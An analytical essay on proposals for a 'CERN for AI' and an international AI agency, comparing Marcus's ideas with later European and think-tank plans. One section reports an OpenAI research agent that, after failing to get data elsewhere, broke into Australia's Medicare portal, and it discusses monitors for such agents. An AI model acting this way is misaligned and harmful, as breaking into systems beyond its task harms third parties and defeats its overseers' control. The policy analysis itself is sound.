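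In a newsletter post that October, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, Marcus said a new proposal from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others resembled the IAAI in many ways. The proposal called for safety reviews before release, audits, licensing, international governance and much more money for safety research. Marcus named a CERN for AI and global governance together as ideas he had long promoted, and ended by supporting a "CERN for AI safety".

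Marcus said that in 2017 he had been thinking about medicine rather than safety. This simplifies the mission he originally proposed, which was to teach machines to read, but in 2023 he did apply the same argument about labs and companies to safety.

The change makes the laboratory's task less well defined than reading drug trials. Marcus wanted a safety laboratory to work on problems such as models generating false information, complying with harmful requests after a user has tricked them, and giving advice without accounting for its possible consequences. A model can pass every known test for these problems and still fail when someone finds a new trick. The laboratory would also need access to companies' best models, which would require either the companies' consent or a regulator that could compel them to provide it. Marcus did not say how the laboratory and the agency would work together.

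Since then, Marcus has emphasized regulation more than the laboratory. In a 2024 conversation with the science-fiction author Ted Chiang, reported by GeekWire, he said he wanted an FDA-like approval process for new forms of AI that pose considerable risks. He thought the federal government, or perhaps international agencies, would have to step in. By September 2026 he was urging people to boycott generative AI.

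### A test case: the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent hacked the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health body.

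OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the weakness four days later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

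OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the right people. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor.

A safety laboratory might have shortened the first delay. It could have developed a monitor, much like Rosa's antivirus for agents, that raised an alarm when an agent with a research task began probing a server for weaknesses. The monitor would have helped only if OpenAI had used it on internal runs as well as public products.

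A coordinating agency could have done more about the later delays by persuading governments to adopt one deadline for reporting incidents and by keeping a list of officials who could be reached at any hour. Countries set a good precedent after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, when they agreed to notify one another, directly or through the IAEA, of nuclear accidents that might affect people across a border. With a similar AI agency, OpenAI would have known whom to contact, though an agency without legal powers still couldn't have forced the company to report.

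Marcus's FDA-like process would probably have missed the breach because he designed it for wide releases, and OpenAI had not released this agent. His lighter rules for small research deployments assume that a system with few users can do little damage, but an agent with internet access can attack other people's computers before it has any customers. A review would have to consider both what a system can reach and how many people use it.

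Australia's planned regulator comes closer to covering this case. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes standards for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. These companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents such as a model acting against its developers' intentions. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could also impose significant penalties on companies that refuse independent checks by the AI Safety Institute.

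These powers would depend heavily on access to the Australian market. A company with no business there could run an agent abroad that breaks into an Australian website, and the regulator would have little power over it. In *Do we need a UN for AI?* (Fox News, 2023), Marcus said that no country, especially a small one, could realistically deal with all the threats alone. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that Albanese also stressed the need for global safeguards.

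### Free speech and expert power

Soon after Marcus and Reuel proposed the IAAI, the libertarian Reason Foundation attacked it in *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*. The foundation's main worry was misinformation. It argued that although governments would impose any penalties, a president or king who wanted to silence critics could cite the agency's experts as a neutral authority. It also asked who would represent "society at large" and who would choose those representatives.

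Marcus and Reuel had only suggested that the agency ask how governments might penalise the spread of misinformation, and most of their plan was about measurement. But Marcus told Fox News that an agency could help countries work out "common penalties", so the foundation had grounds for its concern. The simplest reply is to drop penalties from the plan. An agency could count fake accounts or test hiring software without advising any government on what its citizens may say. It would still need to address representation, on which Marcus and Reuel said only that the world's publics should have a seat at the table.

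The foundation also thought the IAEA and ICAO were poor examples for an AI agency to follow. Their members are governments and their goals are measurable, whereas vast numbers of people use generative AI for purposes nobody can list in advance, and these users could hardly all sign an agreement. This is a strong objection to policing everyone who uses a chatbot, but a much weaker one to inspecting the few companies that train the most powerful models. It becomes somewhat stronger once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because the agency then has no single operator to inspect.

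### Company influence

Marcus and Reuel wanted large technology companies to support the agency that would help govern them. Altman surprised Marcus by supporting the idea at the hearing. Marcus thought Altman was at least partly sincere, but soon afterwards he wrote in *Controlling AI* that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. Large companies might welcome expensive requirements that smaller competitors could not meet.

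His remedy was to include independent scientists, ethicists and representatives of civil society, and to have outsiders audit AI systems after release. That would help, but experts on a committee can't do much if companies decide what they see or pay for their work. An agency with government funding and a legal right to examine models would be more independent than one that relied on donations and goodwill. In a case like the Medicare breach, the agency would have to investigate one of its most prominent supporters.

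### Whether powerful countries would join

At the Senate hearing, Durbin asked how an international body could get the authority to regulate everyone fairly. Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade". He hoped the United States would lead, and argued that companies would want common rules because training separate models for 190 countries would be expensive and waste energy. He overstated the cost, since a company can often keep the same model and change its filters or withhold a feature in one country.

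Altman made a more practical argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said few companies could get enough advanced chips, and the United States had power over those companies and the chip supply, so it could set standards that others would have to work with. That power might bring smaller countries into the agency, but it gives China little reason to trust the agency. It also isn't clear from his argument why the United States would let foreign inspectors into its own companies.

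In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Without American consent, an inspection agency would have no access to most of the leading laboratories. The IAEA's history is a little more encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union both joined it during the Cold War. But both kept their weapons, and the agency's strictest inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons.

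In his slides for a May 2023 talk at the International Monetary Fund, *A very very brief history of AI so far*, Marcus suggested that a voluntary agency would be a good start but might not be enough in the long run. He also sketched a hopeful future in which countries founded the agency that year.

### What exists in late 2026

Countries have not founded the International Agency for AI (IAAI), but several organisations now do parts of the work proposed for it. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, along with a regular meeting for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can advise, as Marcus and Reuel wanted the IAAI to do, but it cannot inspect a company or block a release.

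National AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with Australia, Britain, the United States and the EU among its first members. The institutes compare methods and have tested models together, which is similar to the technical work proposed for the IAAI. Any power to act on the results remains with national governments.

The European Union has gone furthest towards regulation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based. This is a regional version of the regulator Marcus described, although European law does not require every new model to be approved before release, as it does for medicines.

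In September 2026 the US government announced a more modest first step with China, a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. A channel like that might have got news of the Medicare breach to the right officials sooner, but Australia is not part of this one.

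## How other plans for a CERN for AI differ

While governments were setting up parts of an international agency, researchers and think-tanks were designing the laboratory in more detail than Marcus had. Most of them wanted it for different reasons than he did.

### Four purposes

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments could use access to chips to influence AI, distinguishes four kinds of CERN for AI. One would simply supply computing power to large research projects. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train the most advanced models, while a "CERN for AI for Good" would work on problems such as clean energy and medicine. A "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems. Marcus's 2021 plan for reading medical papers belongs under AI for Good, and his 2023 version belongs under AI Safety. His original mission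 of teaching machines to read fits none of the four well, because he mainly wanted to find a new method.

The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos wants something close to the first kind. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), he asked for publicly funded frontier AI that academics could use free of charge, with more computing power for projects that applied for it. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using an internal model stronger than anything it sold. Koukoulopoulos feared that only scientists employed or selected by AI companies would have the best tools. He gave the example of Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years improving a record on the gaps between prime numbers before AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. Public access would have given a stronger tool to her and to everyone trying to beat her result.

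*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two other possibilities. Its Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that bought or developed advanced AI and supplied it to countries unable to build their own. The paper compares this to Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries. Its AI Safety Project, which is closer to CERN, would give leading researchers a large computing budget, engineers and access to companies' models to work on making AI reliable and harder to misuse. The paper cites Marcus and Reuel's agency under a different heading, as an organisation that sets standards. It therefore separates the laboratory from the regulator, which had been confused with each other at the Senate hearing.

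The Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, published the most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. The proposed laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and might eventually train models as advanced as any in the world. The Centre also wanted the laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy and reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

### The Nobel laureate's proposal

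In August 2026, Zazoom's *Una proposta innovativa*, a repost of an article from the Italian news site Bergamonews, reported that the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Giorgio Parisi had proposed a European CERN for AI. The article gave no cost or timetable and did not say where he had proposed it. The proposal almost certainly comes from Contucci, Parisi and colleagues' *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, which they presented at a round table in Bologna on 9 October 2025.

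The manifesto calls for an independent, non-profit centre with a small permanent staff, visiting researchers and a building where they can meet. They would study how AI works and try out new kinds, including models that need less data and computing power. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell all signed it. Russell had told the Geneva summit in 2017 that a CERN for AI would not need immense spending on equipment, but the manifesto calls for "a steadily growing endowment of computing power".

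The petition that accompanies the manifesto describes the centre as a scientific and cultural initiative, not an industrial one. Politicians have since given more weight to industry. Italy's research minister discussed the plan in February 2026 at the Accademia dei Lincei, the national academy of sciences. The academy presented the plan as a remedy for Europe's fragmented research and its dependence on foreign infrastructure.

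### The plans compared

| Plan | Purpose | Members | Cost | What they share | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2017–21 | Machine reading, later for medicine | International, otherwise unspecified | Not given | Researchers and a store of knowledge | Results open to all |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Governments and companies | Not given | Models, training and infrastructure | Controlled access |
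| AI Safety Project | Make AI reliable and harder to misuse | Led by risk-conscious states and labs, then broader | Not given | Computing power, engineers, access to models | Safety findings public, other inventions licensed |
| Centre for Future Generations | Trustworthy AI and European strength | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Data centres, researchers, models | Less open as models become more dangerous |
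| Contucci and colleagues | Understand AI and find new kinds | European, with partners worldwide | Not given | Researchers, a building, computing power | Open source unless it endangers the public |
| Koukoulopoulos | AI for academic research | EU and Canada as likely partners | Points to existing public computing budgets | Frontier AI and computing power | Free basic access, private research data |

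None of these laboratories would have legal power over AI companies. Ho and colleagues come closest, suggesting that countries might have to accept safety rules before they could use the Collaborative's technology. That would put pressure on governments that need the technology, but very little on the United States or China.

The Centre for Future Generations paid the most attention to the laboratory's legal form. It recommended a Joint Undertaking, a body under EU law that can take money from the EU, national governments and companies. It argued that a treaty like CERN's would take too long, whereas EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for Europe's supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. But EU auditors found that EuroHPC had only 36 staff in 2023 and had struggled to recruit specialists. A frontier laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for even scarcer people.

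The Centre also dropped Marcus's idea of a single mission. Under its plan, programme directors would pursue separate ambitious projects for five to seven years each, and the Centre would consider the effort worthwhile even if only about one in ten reached its goal. This spreads the risk but makes failure harder to recognise, because a government that had paid for nine unsuccessful projects would still have to decide whether to wait for the tenth.

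### What the European Commission has funded

Ursula von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission. According to a Euractiv headline that month, cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), she had given a nod to a €100 billion proposal.

In November 2025 the Commission launched something much smaller, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). It is a "virtual institute" with €107 million for its pilot phase, about a thousandth of the sum in the headline, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025). Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* describes RAISE as the Commission's way of keeping von der Leyen's promise, but notes that it links existing facilities across Europe, whereas CERN has a central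 laboratory. Most of the work is meant to help scientists use AI, for example to improve cancer treatments or predict the impact of earthquakes more accurately. The EU has also set aside €600 million to give researchers access to large new data centres, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*.

RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when the Commission was looking for scientists to join its advisory board. In October, Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others promised to contribute, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributions can include models, computing power and software. They may well help researchers, but accepting them from Nvidia and Google does little to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies.

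Koukoulopoulos notes that the Commission has also compared its computing infrastructure to CERN. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and expected at least €20 billion more to follow. The total is about what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its laboratory, but it would pay for several computing sites instead of one institution with a research programme.

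A new laboratory outside RAISE comes closer to the original idea. On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris with the Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it has more than €1 billion in initial funding and is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

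EFAI would study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world, and would have 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026). That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. The Centre for Future Generations noted in early 2025 that companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. EFAI could therefore test new ideas at a useful scale, but it could not match the largest companies' training runs.

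### Ten billion euros a year

The €30–35 billion the Centre asked for over three years comes to €10–11.7 billion a year, roughly eight or nine times the €1.3 billion or so that CERN's member states will contribute in 2026. Data centres account for about €25 billion of the total. Even without them, the laboratory would cost more than CERN, at €1.7–3.3 billion a year.

The figure looks small compared with what companies spend. Microsoft's chief executive said in January 2025 that the company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, about seven times the Centre's yearly budget. Much of Microsoft's money goes on serving customers, an expense a research laboratory could mostly avoid. But if the report Marcus cited is right that Anthropic spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models, a year of the Centre's funding would pay for about one such family of models.

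The Centre for Future Generations replied to such doubts by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built strong models with relatively little money. It argued that newer training methods gave latecomers a chance and that the richest competitor would not necessarily win. That is a fair argument for trying, but it weakens the case for spending €25 billion on data centres before the researchers have found anything that needs them.

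The spending would also continue after three years, because the Centre estimates that AI chips last four years on average. If most of the €25 billion went on chips, replacing them could cost up to €6 billion a year, over four times what CERN's members now contribute annually in total. Governments could start with a smaller laboratory and buy more chips as its projects succeeded. The manifesto proposes something like this, with computing power that grows in stages and draws on machines Europe already has.

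### Publication and secrecy

CERN's results have little direct military or commercial use, but an advanced AI model would be worth stealing from the laboratory that trained it. Anyone who copied the model's weights, the numbers set during training, could run it without the laboratory's permission.

The Centre proposes that the laboratory share less as its models become more dangerous. At first the laboratory would release its models for anyone to download. It would license riskier models to approved companies, and it would keep the weights of the most dangerous ones, letting customers use them only through its own service. For instance, a model that predicted the properties of new materials might be free to everyone, while one that could break into hospital networks would stay on the laboratory's computers.

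By the last stage, a scientist outside the laboratory would have about as much access as an OpenAI customer has now. Member governments, rather than a company, would control the Centre, but it would not be open in the way CERN is. Full members could see the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and be limited to safer research and products.

The English version of the manifesto gives priority to open source "when it does not endanger the public". The Italian version, Unibo Magazine's *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, has no such condition. Only the English version would therefore give the centre grounds to withhold a model that could help someone make a toxin.

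The problem is worse for the Frontier AI Collaborative because its purpose is to spread AI widely. Ho and colleagues suggested that it could use advanced models to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, but acknowledged that models capable of this would be exceptionally easy to misuse. A program that can find a weakness in a power grid can also help someone attack it. Ho and colleagues proposed strictly controlling the models' weights and excluding countries likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, but they still weren't sure that the Collaborative could have models powerful enough to be useful without spreading dangerous ones.

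Koukoulopoulos worried about a different kind of leak, in which a company's model might reproduce or build on unfinished ideas that researchers had typed into its AI system. He wanted strong guarantees that this could not happen. Such confidentiality does not conflict with CERN's example, because a public laboratory could keep a mathematician's notes private until publication and still make the results free.

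### Taking safety researchers from companies

A public safety laboratory might weaken safety work at AI companies. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, thought safety researchers might do better work close to the people building the models. If the best researchers left for a public project, companies could lose the staff most likely to notice a problem. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that companies might do less safety research once a public project was doing it.

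Both papers suggest letting researchers work for a company and the laboratory at once. That would keep experts near the models, but researchers paid mainly by a company might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed it.

The laboratory would also need to study models that companies regard as valuable secrets. Ho and colleagues proposed giving researchers only the access their work required. Researchers testing whether a model gives dangerous advice can send it questions, while those studying its internal workings need the weights but could often use an older, less sensitive model. This compromise would protect companies' secrets, but it would miss some of the risks that matter now. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running inside OpenAI without a public model's usual safeguards, so tests on an older or public version might not have revealed the danger.

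### What people mean by CERN

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER as examples of cooperation between rival powers. The space station is the better example, because the American and Russian space agencies run it together. CERN's founders were all European. The Soviet Union signed cooperation agreements with it from 1967, but Russia was never more than an observer and lost that status in 2022.

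The paper's argument for working with rivals rests only partly on CERN's history. Two countries could take turns increasing their contributions, each adding more only after the other had. The more chips they committed to the shared project, the harder it would be for either to hide a second project of the same size. But the paper also warns that an oppressive government might gain control of such an organisation, and that there is no agreement on how to run one. The Centre for Future Generations avoids the difficulty by admitting only trusted allies, so its laboratory would do little to calm a race with China.

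Some advocates in Europe object that officials have used CERN's name for projects that lack its independence. Attardi (2025), in *finanziamento ricerca innovativa*, wrote that supporters had spent seven years asking for an institute free of the Commission's political control, with a stable yearly budget and its own staff, where researchers decided how to spend the money. RAISE does not fit that description. Il Sole 24 Ore similarly criticized earlier attempts for lacking a central headquarters and CERN's political weight.

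Defenders of the looser plans have reasonable replies, but these do little to address the needs of long, uncertain research, for which a stable budget matters more than wide access. Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission research director, told a conference that RAISE would give a biologist in Copenhagen and a climate scientist in Warsaw the same access to large-scale AI. A network may provide that access better than a single building. The Centre for Future Generations wanted national politicians on the laboratory's board because it thought they would try to influence it anyway and should do so openly.

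### Whose complaint the plans answer

Marcus's original complaint was that companies looked for quick returns while university labs were too small to try anything very different. The Bologna manifesto addresses this most directly, by proposing new kinds of AI and independence from business. Umbria 24's *Un Cern dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes a September 2026 conference on the subject, whose theme was freeing AI research from the need to reach the market within three years. But the article also lists closing Europe's gap with the United States and China among the plan's purposes.

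Koukoulopoulos shares Marcus's distrust of company incentives and his wish for AI to be a public good, but he wants scientists to have the kind of AI that companies already build. The AI Safety Project addresses Marcus's 2023 complaint that companies were not making AI safe enough. The Frontier AI Collaborative is for countries that cannot afford advanced AI, a problem that concerned other speakers at the Geneva summit more than it concerned Marcus.

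The Centre for Future Generations proposed its plan mainly in response to Europe's dependence on foreign companies, but the plan would still reserve at least a quarter of its resources for fundamental research. This would include work on new designs that researchers could prove will behave within set limits. That share would be at least €2.5 billion a year, far more than EFAI is likely to have. EFAI's supporters also talk about relying less on American and Chinese suppliers, but EFAI's plan to study new designs is close to what Marcus asked for in 2017.
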